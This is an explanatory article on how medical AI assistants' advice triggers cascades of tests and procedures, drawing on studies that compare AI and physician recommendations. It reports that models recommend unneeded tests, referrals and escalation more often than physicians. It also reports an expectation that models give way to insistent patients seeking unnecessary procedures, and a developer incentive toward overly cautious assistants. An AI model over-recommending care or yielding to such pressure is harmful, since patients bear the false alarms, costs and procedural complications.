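# Judging medical AI assistants by the tests and procedures they trigger

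## How medical advice leads to further care

Medical assistants are AI systems, usually large language models, that advise patients or clinicians on health questions. Developers and researchers mostly grade them on whether their answers are correct and complete. But advice also leads to further care. A patient who reads that a test is worth having may get it, and an unusual result may lead to a second test, then a specialist visit, then a procedure. Physicians call this a cascade of care. An assistant's benefit to its users depends partly on how these cascades end, which graders can't determine from the answer alone.

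### A 68-year-old asks what to have checked

A healthy 68-year-old with no symptoms might ask an assistant what to have checked at an upcoming yearly doctor's visit. The assistant might list blood pressure, cholesterol, some cancer screening and an electrocardiogram (ECG), a short recording of the heart's electrical activity. *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2020) examined claims from Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people. Among 75,275 healthy patients aged 66 and over who had a yearly wellness visit in 2014, before patients could ask chatbots for such advice, 7.2 percent had a routine ECG around that visit.

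Suppose the patient passes the suggestion on, and the doctor sees no reason to refuse a cheap and painless test. The tracing shows a small abnormality, which would not be unusual. In *Routine Electrocardiogram Screening and Cardiovascular Disease Events in Adults*, a study of 3.7 million people with no history of cardiovascular disease and an average age of only 47, about 22 percent had an abnormal ECG. Most of the abnormalities were minor. The doctor doubts that the finding means anything but refers the patient to a cardiologist. The cardiologist orders a stress test, which records the heart during exercise, and the result is unclear. The cardiologist then performs coronary angiography, threading a thin tube through an artery to the heart and injecting dye so that any narrowing shows on X-ray. The arteries are clear. *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey* (Ganguli,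 Simpkin and colleagues, 2019) gives nearly this sequence as its example of a cascade that turns up nothing significant.

Figures for the last steps come from the *Final Recommendation Statement* (2018) on ECG screening by the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that reviews preventive care. The Task Force found that generally fewer than 3 percent of people without symptoms go on to angiography after an exercise ECG, and that most of those who have angiography turn out to have no narrowed artery. Angiography causes serious harm in about 1.7 percent of patients, including death in 0.1 percent. At the 3 percent rate, roughly 5 of every 10,000 people screened with an exercise ECG would have a serious complication. This estimate is rough because the complication rate comes from registries that include people with symptoms, who may be sicker than this patient.

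The same tracing might also help the patient by revealing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form and so raises the risk of stroke. Many people with the condition feel nothing, and a stroke is often its first sign, as Vaes, Stalpaert and colleagues (2014) note in *The diagnostic accuracy of the MyDiagnostick to detect atrial fibrillation*. The doctor could confirm the rhythm and prescribe an anticoagulant, a drug that makes clots less likely, and so prevent a stroke that would have happened two years later.

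Atrial fibrillation affects about 4 percent of people in their sixties, according to Harskamp (2019) in *Electrocardiographic screening in primary care for cardiovascular disease risk and atrial fibrillation*. *Screening for Atrial Fibrillation*, a survey of primary care staff, starts from the view that screening followed by proper treatment probably reduces strokes. Harskamp was more cautious. In 2019 the large trial that might show better health outcomes was still running, and two earlier trials with 17,803 participants had found no more cases with systematic ECGs than with systematic pulse checks.

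It is hard to say whether the assistant should have suggested the ECG at all. The Task Force recommends against ECG screening for people whose ten-year risk of a cardiovascular event is below 10 percent, and judges the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against it at higher risk. Age raises the risk, so a healthy 68-year-old could be above or below 10 percent. Low-value care is care whose expected benefit to the patient is smaller than its expected harm, or negligible for its cost. The ECG clearly fits that definition if the patient's risk is below 10 percent, but nobody has shown whether it does at higher risk.

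### The links in the chain

Both paths run through the same links, and the chain can break at any of them.

- Advice is what the assistant recommends, whether a test, a visit, a treatment or simply waiting.
- Action is what the patient or clinician then does. Uptake is the share of recommendations that somebody acts on.
- The test result is what the index test (the first test in the chain, here the ECG) shows. It may be normal, abnormal or unclear.
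- Follow-up is the care that the index test or its result sets off. These later tests, visits, procedures and treatments make up the cascade.
- Diagnosis is the label the patient ends up with, if any. It can be wrong, and it can also be right and make no difference.
- Benefit or harm is the change in the patient's life compared with what would have happened without the advice. Worry, cost and lost time count here along with strokes and complications.

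The comparison in the last item also applies to earlier steps in the chain. Induced care is any care, useful or not, that would not have happened without the assistant's advice. If the doctor would have ordered the ECG anyway, as doctors did for 7 percent of those Medicare patients, the ECG is not induced care. Similarly, if the doctor would have felt the irregular pulse anyway, preventing the stroke does not count as a benefit of the assistant.

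The idea of a cascade of care long predates chatbots. Mold and Stein (1986) described it in *The cascade effect in the clinical care of patients*, a short article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the physician Richard Deyo discussed it in a 2002 review of medical technology. Ganguli (2022), in *Curbing Cascades of Care*, cites both in defining a cascade as a seemingly unstoppable series of medical services, often started by an unnecessary test or an unexpected result, and driven by the wish to avoid even the slightest risk of missing something deadly. In a survey of 376 US internists by Ganguli and colleagues, 91 percent had seen a cascade lead to a clinically important and treatable discovery, and 94 percent had seen one end without such a discovery, which happened more often.

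More people now receive advice at the first step toward further care. More than 300 million people a week bring health-related questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), up from 230 million in January, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). Both figures are OpenAI's own and include questions about exercise routines as well as chest pain. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which draws on a year of conversations that volunteers shared, ranks health as the most common subject, at about one in ten ChatGPT conversations.

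*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted in June 2026. It found that 34 percent use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, compared with 17 percent of people aged 65 and over. Fifteen percent of adults use them to help decide whether to see a doctor, and a fifth use them to understand lab results, so an assistant can influence care both before and after a test. AI advice can also reduce care. FOX 5 New York's *AI shaping our health care decisions* cites a Gallup poll in which 19 percent felt able to skip a medical test after consulting AI.

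A doctor could go an entire career without seeing a complication that occurs in 5 of every 10,000 patients, but an AI system with hundreds of millions of users may repeat the same suggestion often enough for rare harms and benefits to affect many people.

### Why most positive results can be false

A patient's next steps depend heavily on the test result, and how far to trust that result depends on more than the quality of the test. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the test correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. Neither gives the probability that a patient with an abnormal result has the disease, which is what that patient will want to know. That probability is the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct.

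*Lead-I ECG for detecting atrial fibrillation in patients attending primary care* pools studies of small single-lead ECG devices. When a trained professional read the tracing, sensitivity was 93.9 percent and specificity 96.5 percent. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people taking this test, 10 have undiagnosed atrial fibrillation. This 1 percent rate is an assumption, set below Harskamp's 4 percent because his figure includes people who already have the diagnosis.

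| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Has atrial fibrillation | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Does not have it | 35 | 955 | 990 |
| Total | 44 | 956 | 1,000 |

Of the 44 people with a positive result, 9 have the condition. The positive predictive value is about one in five, from a test that is right more than 96 percent of the time. The false results win because the healthy group is so large: 3.5 percent of 990 people is more than 94 percent of 10. In general,

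positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

where prevalence is the share of the tested people who have the disease. Raise it to 4 percent and the same test gives 38 true positives and 34 false ones, so slightly more than half the alarms are real. A negative result, by contrast, is very reassuring in the table: 955 of 956 are correct.

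Published predictive values can mislead for this reason. In *Primary Care Physicians’ Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation*, 196 doctors read tracings with a sensitivity of 74 percent, a specificity of 85 percent and a positive predictive value of 83 percent. Those figures are consistent only if about half the tracings showed atrial fibrillation. Among the 1,000 people in the table, the same doctors would flag about 7 correctly and about 149 wrongly, so the predictive value would fall below 5 percent.

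The arithmetic also shows why doctors follow up. Suppose the 44 people took a second test that was just as accurate and whose errors were independent of the first test's. Eight or nine of the 9 would test positive again, but only about one of the 35. Retesting is therefore a sensible response to a doubtful result, though it helps less when the same problem causes errors in both tests and is more harmful when the second test is an angiogram.

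### False positives, incidental findings and overdiagnosis

The 35 people in the table have false positives, meaning the test indicates a disease they do not have. Ganguli describes Rodrigo, a healthy 30-year-old whose doctor heard a probably harmless heart murmur at a yearly visit. An ultrasound of the heart suggested high pressure in his lung arteries. He saw a cardiologist and went into the hospital, where doctors passed a catheter into his heart and measured normal pressure. A good enough follow-up test corrects a false positive but burdens the patient. Without one, the error can lead to treatment. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 Swedish primary care patients in whom ECG software had detected one of those two rhythms. The software was wrong about 89 of them. Doctors failed to correct 36 of the errors, and 12 patients received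 anticoagulants, which can cause bleeding, for a disease they did not have.

An incidental finding is an abnormality unrelated to the reason for the test, and it may be real. A chest X-ray for a cough might show an early cancer and save the patient's life. Other findings lead to more tests without helping the patient. Patient Safety Solutions' *Medical Overuse Is Not Just An Economic Problem* (2021) describes a published case in which scattered nodules led to a follow-up scan, a PET scan, a surgical evaluation and another scan. The category is less clear for the 68-year-old, because a routine ECG in someone without symptoms isn't done for a very specific reason, so almost anything it shows could count as incidental.

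Overdiagnosis, the correct detection of a condition that would never have caused the patient symptoms or death, is harder to see. If the 68-year-old has atrial fibrillation but would never have had a stroke from it, the ECG and the cardiologist are both right, but the anticoagulant adds risk without benefit. Another test will only confirm the diagnosis. Because no one can tell which patients were overdiagnosed, even afterwards, researchers estimate overdiagnosis across groups of people. Patient Safety Solutions describes another patient whose unnecessary heart scan showed coronary artery disease. The patient had angiography and then triple bypass surgery, which led to heart failure as a complication. The disease was real, but no one can now find out whether it would ever have troubled the patient.

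### How a correct answer can lead to harmful care

The assistant told the 68-year-old that an ECG can detect atrial fibrillation, that atrial fibrillation can cause strokes, and that treatment can prevent them. A physician checking these statements one by one would find nothing to correct. The harm arises because they describe what the test can do, while the patient needs to know what it is likely to do for a healthy person of 68, including the chance of a false alarm. Ganguli points out that each later step in a cascade seems to follow rationally from the one before, but the steps together can do substantial harm. Doctors are also under pressure to continue the cascade. When Ganguli and colleagues asked internists why they had pursued their most recent incidental finding, 59 percent said it seemed clinically important, but 44 percent cited the norms of their practice or community, 31 percent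 feared a lawsuit, and 20 percent said the patient had asked. An assistant's answer can easily prompt a patient to ask. The patient may also misunderstand the answer. Ranji, in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, describes a randomized study in which a model gave accurate advice on its own, but accuracy dropped dramatically when members of the public supplied the information, partly because they left out details or misread the reply.

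## What assistants recommend compared with physicians

Tests and procedures start with advice, so it matters whether an assistant recommends more care than a physician would for the same patient. Two research groups published experiments on this in October 2026, and their results seem hard to reconcile at first. In one, assistants wrote treatment plans that cost three times as much as those of the physicians who had seen the patients. In the other, assistants turned down nearly 95 percent of unneeded tests and treatments.

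### Open treatment plans

Dvir Aran of the Technion in Israel, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford and colleagues gave 24 AI systems the notes from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits in the United States. Each system wrote its own plan from the patient's presenting information, and the researchers compared it with the treating physician's documented plan, as Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes. The notes came from MTSamples, a public collection, according to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026). Separate language models pulled the individual orders out of both sets of plans, and the researchers priced them at 2026 Medicare rates.

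Plans from the twenty general-purpose models cost an average of $314 a visit, compared with $97 for the physicians' plans. The averages for individual models ranged from $209, more than twice the physicians' figure, to $599. Plans from systems built specifically for medicine were no less expensive.

| Average cost per visit | Physicians | General-purpose models | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
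| Diagnostic tests | $71 | $176 | $105 |
| Everything else, mainly referrals | $26 | $138 | $112 |
| Total | $97 | $314 | $217 |

The second row is the total minus the tests. Tests and referrals each account for about half of the gap, but the proportional difference is far larger for referrals, which the models recommended roughly five times as often as physicians did. The models also recommended nearly twice as many new medications.

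Most of the extra testing came in the 133 visits, two-thirds of the total, where the physician had ordered no tests. The assistants added tests in 45 to 79 percent of these visits, depending on the system. If they also ordered tests in every visit where the physician did, 63 to 86 percent of all patients would have had a test on an assistant's advice, compared with 33.5 percent on a physician's.

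TechTarget lists the tests that the models added most often: a complete blood count, a comprehensive metabolic panel (a set of blood chemistry measurements), hemoglobin A1c for diabetes, a thyroid test and a lipid panel. Stanford Health Policy calls this kind of order boilerplate. But these blood tests can't account for most of the added cost. Under its laboratory fee schedule, Medicare has for years paid about $8 to $17 for each of them, or just under $60 for all five. If all of the extra $105 a visit came from the 133 visits without physician-ordered tests, a visit with added tests would have had about $250 worth of them. Scans or other expensive tests must therefore account for much of the added cost, even though blood tests are more common.

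Cost is a poor guide to which of these orders matters most to the patient. A routine ECG is also cheap, but it led to an angiogram for the 68-year-old. The $314 is based only on the prices of the orders in each plan, so it excludes the repeat tests, specialist procedures or complications that could follow.

The researchers also told the systems to be cost-conscious in some prompts and extremely unwilling to spend money in others. Both instructions made the plans cheaper, but the plans still cost more than the physicians' did. Somebody who deploys an assistant could therefore remove part of the excess cost with a sentence of instructions. However, a lower total does not show whether the systems dropped the right orders.

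Part of the gap may come from differences in what the plans contain. A physician's note records what the physician has decided to do, while a model's plan may list whatever a careful doctor could consider. Aran describes the output as "suggestions, not plans of care". If the software that extracted the orders counted "consider a thyroid test" as an order, it would inflate the models' total more than the physicians', whose terser notes gave it fewer chances to make that mistake. However, MTSamples is public, so some models may have been trained on these notes, including the physicians' plans. Anything they retained should have narrowed the gap by making their plans more like the physicians'.

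### Tests that a list already warns against

The second experiment tested whether models can identify when a patient does not need a particular test or treatment. Dean Ariel, a family doctor and researcher at the Israeli health organization Clalit, Guy Laban of Ben-Gurion University and colleagues started from Choosing Wisely, a campaign that the American Board of Internal Medicine founded in 2012. It collects medical societies' recommendations on tests and treatments that are better avoided.

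*Language Models Only Rarely Recommend Unnecessary Tests* (Blizovsky, 2026, in Hebrew) reports that the team picked 15 of the recommendations and built 225 clinical scenarios from them. In some scenarios, the patient needs no intervention. In parallel versions, the researchers added details that justify the test or treatment. A pair about back pain might describe the same patient with and without new weakness in one leg, and only the weakness would justify an MRI scan. Without the parallel versions, an assistant could get a perfect score by recommending against every test and treatment.

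The six commercial models tested recommended care in 5.4 percent of the cases that didn't need it (the unnecessary-care rate) and failed to recommend it in 0.6 percent of the cases that did (the missed-care rate). Guetta (2026) adds in another Hebrew report, *Asking the Chat Whether to Get Tested*, that most of the errors were on topics where professionals disagree.

Two of the 15 topics stand out. The models recommended unneeded ECGs in 28.3 percent of responses about low-risk patients, and unneeded ultrasounds in 42.8 percent of cases of small thyroid nodules that doctors had found by chance, according to Swan (2026), in *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*. By a rough calculation, if all topics carried equal weight, these two would account for almost nine-tenths of the unneeded recommendations, and the rate on the other 13 would average about 0.8 percent. The models therefore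 hardly ever recommended unneeded tests on most topics, but they often did so for the test that the 68-year-old might have asked about.

Attributing the ECG errors to disagreement among experts is a little generous, since the Task Force clearly advises against the test for people at low risk, although clinical practice varies. Ariel's own explanation, that the models learned from human clinical literature, including what he calls "our less disciplined habits", also covers these errors.

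The choice of model mattered too. Laban warned that different chatbots could give sharply conflicting advice on identical cases, with rates of unneeded testing from below 10 percent to 80 percent. That range must refer to particular topics, because a single model at 80 percent overall would have pushed the average of six models above 13 percent. On the disputed questions, whether a patient is advised to get a test may depend on which app they use.

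Guetta notes that the researchers did not test how the models respond to a patient who insists, and Ariel expects the models to do worse in that case. He thinks they have become much better at holding their position when they recognize a potential danger, but that a user can eventually persuade them. His example is a patient who has had stomach pain for two weeks and wants a colonoscopy without a medical reason. The procedure involves sedation and can injure the bowel. A real patient who wants one will probably not stop at the first refusal, so the 5.4 percent may be too low for conversations with determined users.

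### One test or a whole plan

Each of Ariel's scenarios tests whether the model recommends a particular test or treatment that a society has singled out, while Aran's team counted every order in the plan. An assistant that correctly refused an MRI for back pain but added a blood panel and a referral to a spine specialist could do well on the first measure while running up costs on the second.

A low error rate per test also adds up over a whole plan. Suppose a visit offers *n* separate opportunities to recommend something unneeded, and a model takes each one with probability *r*, independently of the others. Then

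probability of at least one unneeded recommendation = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

With *r* at 5.4 percent, the result is 46 percent for 11 opportunities and 79 percent for 28. These figures almost exactly match the shares of no-test visits in which Aran's most and least sparing systems added tests. A doctor can easily think of 11 things to check in a tired patient of 60, so the same model could plausibly produce both results.

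The match depends on the 5.4 percent, though, and most of that figure comes from the ECG and thyroid questions. The other topics would average 0.8 percent, and at that rate 11 opportunities give 8 percent and 28 give 20 percent, well below what Aran's team saw. The arithmetic can explain the whole gap only if models are worse at judging ordinary tests than at judging most Choosing Wisely topics. That seems likely, because medical societies have published the Choosing Wisely recommendations, often with reasons, and they probably appear many times in the models' training data. There is far less text on when a particular patient doesn't need a thyroid test.

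The wording of the question may also matter. *Asking the Chat*, *Language Models Only Rarely Recommend Unnecessary Tests* and Swan's article all describe Ariel's scenarios but leave unclear how much the questions drew attention to the test at issue. The best evidence that wording can change the answer comes from mental health care. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) reports an audit of 41 models on 19 vignettes (written patient cases). The researchers collected 35,055 free-text answers to five questions about the cases and extracted every intervention the models named. They also had 29 of the models rate the full lists of options for the same cases on a seven-point scale.

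The models mostly recommended options they had rated well. But when a question asked for a specific type of intervention, their initial choices more often included options they had rated below zero, usually with conditions attached. A request for a treatment plan, which customarily includes tests, referrals and medications, could also lead models to recommend options they rate poorly. This is an inference from therapies to blood tests. Presenting the same patients to the same models in both formats would test it directly.

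The audit also varied whether the user was a clinician, someone caring for a relative or friend, or the person with the symptoms. Many models gave clinicians something like a specialist's consultation and gave lay users simpler, more hedged advice. Aran's systems worked from clinical notes, so their long plans may not match what a patient would see after typing the same complaint into a chatbot.

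Models tend to recommend more care than physicians do, even when the question is yes-or-no. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares the two on three yes-or-no decisions: whether the patient can manage the problem at home, should come in for a visit, and needs resources such as tests or referrals. On the basic scenarios, most models were about as accurate as the physicians, but most escalated care unnecessarily more often, and several recommended self-care much less often.

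Two advisers can be equally accurate and still differ greatly in how many unneeded visits they recommend. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, half need a visit. A physician misses 5 of the needed visits and recommends 5 unneeded ones, while a model misses 1 and recommends 9 unneeded ones, so each gets 90 cases right. An assistant for the general public would face something closer to 1,000 people of whom only 100 need a visit. At the same error rates, the physician would miss 10 people who need care and send in 90 who don't, while the model would miss 2 and send in 162. The model would then be less accurate than the physician, and each additional person it caught would come with nine additional unneeded visits. That many extra visits may be justified to catch a heart attack but not a cold.

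GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT when it launched in November 2022, was already overly cautious in its recommendations for emergency patients. It had high sensitivity at the expense of specificity, and its accuracy was on average 24 percent lower than a resident physician's. Models have improved a great deal since then, so its accuracy is only of historical interest, but newer models still seem to err in the same direction.

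Many answers don't give a clear yes or no. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) found that models' agreement with the Task Force's recommendations on preventive care varied, and that models deviated mainly by avoiding definite statements. Newer models agreed much more often, and certain ways of prompting also improved agreement. Better knowledge of written recommendations is consistent with the low error rates on most of Ariel's topics.

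Hedged answers make the two experiments harder to compare. If a model answers "an ECG isn't usually necessary at your age, but you could discuss one with your doctor," a grader judging whether it recommended the test could reasonably count this as restraint, while software that collects every test in a plan could count it as an order. The 68-year-old has an appointment next week and may well discuss an ECG with the doctor, but how often people act on such a remark would have to be measured separately.

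If an open request invites long lists, limiting the list should help, and one experiment on preventive care partly supports this. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) compares how models and physicians prioritized preventive services for two patients, for a long visit and a short one, and scores their choices by the life-years the services would gain. Under the prompt that made the models most selective, they rated about 10 services highly for the first patient when the visit was long and about 5 when it was short. For the second patient, they rated about 7 and 4 highly.

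The models' choices scored modestly better than the physicians' for long visits, but level or worse for short ones. Although the models could shorten their lists, physicians were at least as good at deciding what to keep when there was little time. The comparison covered only two patients, and newer models have since overtaken those tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2. Still, the result is a reason to check what Aran's cost-conscious prompts removed before treating a cheaper plan as better.

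### Physicians as the standard

All of Aran's figures depend on the reference plan, the management plan against which researchers compare the assistant's plan. Here, the reference plan was the one the treating physician wrote down. If physicians order too few tests, some of the $217 difference is the cost of care that patients should have had.

Nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and caught tests or other orders that the physician had omitted, according to TechTarget. This is a substantial benefit, but it counts as an expense in a comparison of costs. Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025) describes a study of video visits in which an AI system used the patient's answers and medical record to suggest prescriptions, laboratory tests and referrals. Graders rated the system's initial recommendations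 higher than the physicians' final decisions.

Graders have biases too, and a preference for thorough answers would favor the side that orders more tests. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* compares models with local doctors and nurses on a five-point scale. The best model beat the general practitioners by 0.83 points on average. The practitioners scored 4.02 for leaving out irrelevant content but only 3.38 for avoiding omissions of important information. The researchers thought the graders seemed to favor the models' structured, comprehensive responses over the clinicians' shorter ones. That preference can't fully explain the gap, because the models also did better than the clinicians at leaving out irrelevant content. But graders can't reward a physician for considering and rejecting a test without mentioning it, and rubrics that give points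 for each item mentioned can have the same effect.

Physicians also sometimes order too much. HealthDay's *Greater physician knowledge linked to lower use of low value services* (2026) describes an analysis by Jonathan Vandergrift of the American Board of Internal Medicine and colleagues. It covered 7,089 general internists, their 898,365 Medicare patients aged 67 and over, and 25 low-value services. Patients whose physician scored in the top quarter on a test of clinical knowledge were less likely to receive any of these services during the year, but 31 percent of them still received at least one. The $97 in Aran's comparison therefore probably includes some waste, and a physician who ordered only what patients needed might have spent less on some visits and more on others.

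This also affects how to read Ariel's result. His team measured the models against written recommendations, while Aran's measured them against what doctors did. An assistant that follows every recommendation will seem to order too much beside a doctor who skips recommended care, and too little beside one who orders an ECG at each yearly visit. Comparing the models' 5.4 percent with the internists' 31 percent would be a poor way to judge which is more careful, because the first figure is a rate per answer and the second covers 25 services over a whole year.

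The comparison is also difficult because the physician knew more than the note contains. Having seen the patient, the physician may have known that a blood count last month was normal or that the patient had already refused a referral. A model working from the note alone might sensibly recommend a blood count. In ordinary use it could first ask whether the patient had had one recently, but it can't do that when it has to write a plan from a fixed note. Some of the extra orders may therefore reflect missing information more than poor judgment, though they would still be unneeded if someone carried them out. Aran and colleagues conclude that the clinician who has seen the patient must decide what to order, and that deployment without that step could lead to the full excess they measured.

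Under-testing by physicians appears to explain only part of the excess. At the middle of the range, a system added tests in about 82 of the 133 visits where the physician had ordered none. The guideline-based catches occurred in nearly a fifth of plans, or just under 40 of 200. Even if every catch was a missing test and fell in one of those 82 visits, about half of the 82 would have added tests that no catch accounts for. Both assumptions favor the models, since some catches may have been other kinds of orders or may have come in visits where the physician did order tests.

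Some of those remaining tests are still worthwhile, because a test can be reasonable for a patient the guidelines don't cover. The estimate also leaves out the referrals, which made up the other half of the gap and have no comparable breakdown. To find out how many of the added orders were worthwhile, physicians would need to review each one alongside the patient's full record, ideally without knowing whether a colleague or a model had proposed it.

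## Whether patients and clinicians act on the advice

An assistant can recommend three times as much care as a physician and still cause very little of it. A recommendation causes care only if someone acts on it who would not have done so anyway. Researchers therefore need to know both the uptake and the counterfactual, which here means the share of the same people who would have had the test without the advice. Then

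induced tests = recommendations × (uptake − share who would have had the test anyway)

Suppose 100 people with doctor's appointments ask an assistant about a thyroid test. The assistant recommends it to 60 of them. Without the assistant, their doctors would have ordered it for 20.

| | Assistant recommends the test | Assistant advises against it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 60 | 40 | 100 |
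| Would have had the test anyway | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Have the test after the advice | 18 | 5 | 23 |

Of the 60 people the assistant advised to have a test, 18 (30 percent) had it. But 12 of those 18 would have had the test anyway, so the advice induced only 6 tests. It also led 3 people to go without a test that their doctor would have ordered. The assistant therefore recommended 40 more tests than the doctors would have, but the net increase was only 3. Even with this small net increase, the advice could have done harm, because the 3 people who went without may have needed the test more than the 6 who gained one.

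Records sometimes show roughly how many patients would have had a test without the advice. For example, 7 percent of healthy Medicare patients had a routine ECG. If 20 percent of similar patients had one after an assistant suggested it, the advice would account for about 13 percentage points. Almost none of the extra orders in Aran's comparison would have happened without the advice, because the physician had seen the patient and not ordered them. Even so, if people acted on only 10 percent of those orders, cheap and expensive alike, the $217 cost gap would shrink to about $22 a visit.

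### Choosing a level of care

The best evidence on patients comes from a randomized study of how urgently people decide to seek help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios and asked them to respond as if they were at home with the symptoms. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed which of five levels of care was best for each: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance.

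The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

Given the full scenario directly, the models chose the right level of care 56.3 percent of the time on average and named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using those models chose the right level of care no more than 44.2 percent of the time and named a relevant condition no more than 34.5 percent of the time. The control group, which shows what people would have done without an assistant, did about equally well on the level of care and better on the conditions. Access to these models therefore had no measurable effect on how often people chose the right level of care.

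Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 chose slightly more urgent care than the control group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that the assistants weren't sending large numbers of people to hospital needlessly, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. With 600 answers in each group, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy between two groups is 5 to 6 percentage points, and a shift of that size would mean a great many extra visits if it held for everyone who uses chatbots. Bean and colleagues recommend watching for such a shift because developers may have an incentive to build cautious assistants that send people to doctors.

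The models sometimes failed to mention relevant conditions because users left out information. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user added symptoms later. Across all conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66 to 73 percent of the time, well below their rate when given the whole scenario. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

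Users then lost more of the advice when they decided what to believe. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 38.7 percent were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. If patients are no better at choosing among suggested tests, those given a list of ten can't be relied on to pick out the two worth having. That is an extrapolation, since the study covered conditions and levels of care, not tests.

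The participants were also healthy people paid £2.25 to play a part. Someone with real chest pain might follow advice more readily, or ignore it out of fear. The models date from 2024, and today's are much better at medicine, but better medical knowledge alone doesn't solve a problem caused by a user leaving out a symptom.

Having a second model play the patient would be a cheaper way to measure uptake. Bean's team also tried this, but the simulated patients' scores only weakly predicted those of real participants using the same assistant. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3 percent of the time, and they varied far less than people did. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they were either always right or always wrong.

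### Asking a doctor for a test

A patient can follow advice to see a doctor without anyone's permission, but most tests need a clinician's order. The patient has to raise the suggested test, and the clinician has to agree. This could happen often. A quarter of US adults use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, according to Kikuchi and colleagues. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report on a West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025. Among people who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 59 percent had used it for research before seeing a doctor.

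There is little direct evidence on requests for tests. The closest is *Generative AI use before medical visits* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026), a survey of 1,044 adults in Poland. Of the 827 people who used AI for health questions, 420, or about half, reported requests for additional testing. That rate almost certainly doesn't apply to the general population, because the researchers recruited mainly through Instagram, starting with an account about AI, and 84 percent of respondents used AI for health. Requests also don't always lead to tests, and some of these people would have asked for one after an ordinary internet search.

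The same survey suggests that doctors often don't know when AI has prompted a patient's request. Among the 519 people who had used AI before a visit, 82.5 percent said they had not told a physician about it. The survey did not confirm that each of them then saw a physician, so some may never have had the chance. But if patients commonly don't mention their AI use, researchers can't find AI-prompted tests by searching medical notes for mentions of a chatbot.

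When patients bring up what an AI told them, doctors mostly seem receptive. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* asked 524 people how their doctor had reacted to AI information about symptoms. Collaborative responses, such as an offer to review the information together, were described by 58.2 percent, while fewer than 9 percent described a dismissive or defensive one. Such a review could lead to a test or to an explanation of why the patient doesn't need one.

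Doctors sometimes refuse to order tests for conditions that AI suggests. *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, an analysis of Reddit posts, includes a user whose AI systems repeatedly suggested the same diagnosis. Clinicians considered it too rare and declined to test for it, although the user kept trying. But refusing takes effort, and a busy doctor may find it quicker to order a blood test than to argue against one. In *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, Almalki and AlMubarak (2026) surveyed 393 physicians in Saudi Arabia, two-thirds of whom had met patients informed by AI. Most reported longer consultations and challenges to their decisions.

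Many people also report that AI led them to use less medical care. Besides the 19 percent in the Gallup survey who said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, 14 percent of recent users said it had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese project that 14 percent to 14 million adults. That seems high, since only a quarter of US adults had ever used AI for health information, and 14 percent of that group would be about 9 million. In the UK, one in seven adults have used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or a National Health Service provider (Bowthorpe 2026, *One in seven use chatbots instead of contacting GP*).

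*Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of Saudi consumers, found that 25.3 percent had sought care because an AI tool recommended it, and 22.3 percent had postponed a visit because one reassured them. The difference between these figures doesn't show the net effect on visits, because the survey counted people rather than visits and the same person may have done both. Someone who says the AI sent them to the doctor might have gone anyway, and a patient who skipped a test has no good way of knowing whether it was necessary.

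### What physicians add to their plans

Physicians can order tests themselves, so advice to them can affect care more directly than advice to patients. The most detailed evidence on how they use it comes from a study by Google with the publisher of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), nine primary care physicians wrote management plans for 200 fictional patients, with one physician for each patient. Immediately after writing each plan, the physician saw an AI system's recommendation and could revise the plan. An automated grader compared both versions with BMJ Best Practice.

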